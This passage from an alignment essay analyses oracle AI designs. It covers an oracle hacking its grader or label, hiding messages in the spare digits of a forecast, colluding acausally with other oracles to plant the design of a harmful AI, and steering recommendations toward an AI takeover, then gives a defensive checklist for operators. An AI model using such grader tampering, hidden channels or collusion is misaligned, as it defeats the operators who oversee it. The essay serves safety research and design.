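Every design with erasures needs a program to grade answers that people aren't allowed to read. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought this just moved the difficulty to the program. The grade comes from a physical machine, and a capable oracle might corrupt the machine or the label. People couldn't catch this by reading the erased answers. In his comments on Dai's post, Turner compared securing the grader to building a secure box, since in both cases "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you".

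Dai replied that an oracle might still find a way to attack the machine, but that the risk seemed much lower if the machine only stores the answer until the label exists and then computes a simple distance between the two, a subtraction that leaves little to exploit.

Christiano thought the question was about training, because gradient descent doesn't optimise for hacking the grader. This led Dai to distinguish two models that training might produce. One tries to minimise the true distance between its answer and the label, and the other tries to minimise the number the grader reports. They behave identically until there is a chance to hack the grader, so training can't distinguish between them. Dai then realised that even the first model isn't safe, because it could reduce the true distance by breaking out and changing the label. To be safe, the oracle would have to minimise its loss while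 acting as if it couldn't influence the label, even when it could. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and withdrew his claim that a simple scorer rules out reward hacking. A simple scorer still helps, because it blocks the easier ways to hack the reward.

Dai also lists the danger that a hostile AI or government will control the label by the time it is due. Suppose this has probability q, and the hostile party gives a perfect score to answers that serve it and the worst possible score to all others. In the bank example, the oracle expects a better score from an honest 5% than from a false 100% unless q is above 47%. But squared error barely penalizes small changes. Moving the forecast from 5% to 5.001% lowers the expected score by only 10⁻¹⁰, so the oracle gains from the change if q is above one in ten billion, and the remaining digits can carry a message with almost no loss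 of score. Rounding forecasts to whole percentages before scoring them makes the penalty for the smallest change a million times as large and leaves only 101 possible answers.

Sometimes there is no label. In *Contest*, Dai noted that an oracle trained to predict newspapers can't predict a disaster that disables its scoring, which could give its users a false sense of security. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of a run, and four in five runs also shut down the website where the machine looks up the result. If the machine discards cases without a label, the oracle learns to forecast about 1%. Counting a missing label as a run fixes this, but then every ordinary website failure also gets counted as a run. A second source of labels costs more but causes fewer false alarms.

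Operators can check the grader without reading any erased answers. They can feed it invented answers whose correct scores they know, or they can have a second program on another machine recompute the scores and then compare only the two sets of scores. These checks would catch faults and crude tampering, but not an oracle that could corrupt both machines.

### Oracles that reason alike

Joe Collman, a reader, imagined one oracle rescuing another before its shutdown. He argued that an answer can be evidence about what earlier oracles of the same design did, even though it did not affect them.

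In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong describes how two counterfactual oracles could exploit this. Each uses the last digits of its forecast to hide the design of an AI that would give the other the maximum reward. Neither gains anything from its own message, but if the two reason alike, an oracle that includes the design can expect the other to have done the same.

Let k be the amount by which an oracle's decision to cooperate raises its estimate of the probability that the other cooperates. Let G be the gain from a perfect score and c the cost of the hidden digits. If the other oracle's message would work, the expected gain after an erasure is

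k(1 − ε)G − c,

because people read the other message with probability 1 − ε. For the bank, G is 0.0475 and c is about 10⁻¹⁰. At an erasure rate of 1%, the deal pays if k is greater than about two in a billion. A few spare digits can't hold the design of an AI, so for a single number the assumption that the message works is far-fetched. It is less far-fetched for an oracle that writes long texts.

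A shared draw makes this deal worthless. When one oracle's answer counts, nobody reads the other's, so the first term disappears and only the loss remains. The pause must also last until the outcome is known, because otherwise an oracle that answers a few days later could take the other oracle's place in the deal. Collman's version still works under both measures, because people read the earlier oracle's message before the draw.

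It is hard to say how likely an oracle is to reason like this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) studies idealised agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about what similar agents, such as other instances of the same base model, will do. It therefore cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, whereas an agent that considers only what its choice causes defects. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent starts with a certain preference for simple explanations, it always sees some connection between its own behaviour and its environment, because a world with similar agents in it takes less code to describe. They welcome this as a basis for cooperation, but an operator has to prevent oracles from cooperating. The proof doesn't show how strong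 the connection would be in a trained oracle, though k doesn't have to be large.

Ordinary scores won't reveal the problem because, as *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out, an oracle that reasons this way can behave just like a causal reasoner on all its training examples and differ only when there is something to gain. Developers could instead have copies of the oracle play harmless games against each other and see whether they cooperate when each would do better by defecting. Using differently built models for related questions should make k smaller, but the operator has to maintain several systems.

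A commenter on *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* argues that none of this reasoning is necessary. Suppose one oracle forecasts stock prices and another forecasts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. Both forecasts could encode the same harmful AI, which would then manipulate markets and harvests to make them come true. Causal reasoning and a single-episode objective don't exclude this, because each oracle correctly predicts what would happen in its own absence. But this is only one of many self-consistent pairs of forecasts, and two oracles that start from ordinary estimates and adjust to each other, as in the price example, seem very unlikely to arrive at it.

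### Harmful answers without a motive

Erasures remove a reason to write something harmful, but they don't filter what the oracle writes. If next month's research posts would include instructions for making a dangerous virus, the oracle scores best by predicting them. The noise baseline has a similar gap because it doesn't penalize the message's content.

Limiting the length of answers lowers the risk. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe, or send messages shorter than the shortest one they think could be dangerous. In their example, the limit is 5 bits, which allows 32 answers. If the people who vet the list overlook a danger in one answer out of 10,000, a list of 32 has a 0.3% chance of containing a dangerous answer. At 10 bits, or 1,024 answers, the chance is 9.7%, and at 20 bits a dangerous answer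 is practically certain.

Splitting a 10-bit answer between two 5-bit oracles doesn't get around this. Halves that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both released. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow it only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers before it is rewarded, so those answers can affect the outcome they are scored on. The oracle therefore suits questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best, a property Armstrong and O'Rourke call "top answer preserving". Suppose a recommendation adds five percentage points to a stock's return. If the best stock would beat the others by eight points anyway, the oracle has to name it to get full marks. If its lead would be only two points, the oracle can name the runner-up and make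 it the winner.

A version of the earlier problem can still arise when the oracle chooses from a vetted list. In *Contest*, people ask an oracle to choose among several actions, one of which would stop a harmful AI that is about to take over. If that AI would give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle recommends a different action.

Short answers and erasures work well together. A counterfactual oracle that answers in whole percentages has no reason to raise a false alarm, and it can't accidentally print a recipe for a virus. But restricting answers this way rules out predicted posts and articles, which the contest rewarded most. Someone has to review those before others read them, and the reviewer is the first person exposed to them.

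### A checklist for operators

1. Make one erasure draw per topic and period, covering every copy of the model, every rephrasing and every firm that will take part. Seal all the answers first.
2. After an erasure, keep all oracles away from the topic until the outcome is known. If the oracle predicts text, pause every oracle on every topic.
3. Log the questions that people ask after erasures, and compare the outcomes with and without a follow-up question.
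4. Use whole percentages or a vetted list wherever they are enough, and round before scoring.
5. Choose the source of the label, a backup source and a rule for missing labels before the oracle answers. Test the grader with invented answers.
6. Before asking for text, ask how likely it is that an AI will have written it by then. Don't request work that people couldn't plausibly have done in the time.
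7. Have someone review live text as carefully as text from an AI without any baseline.
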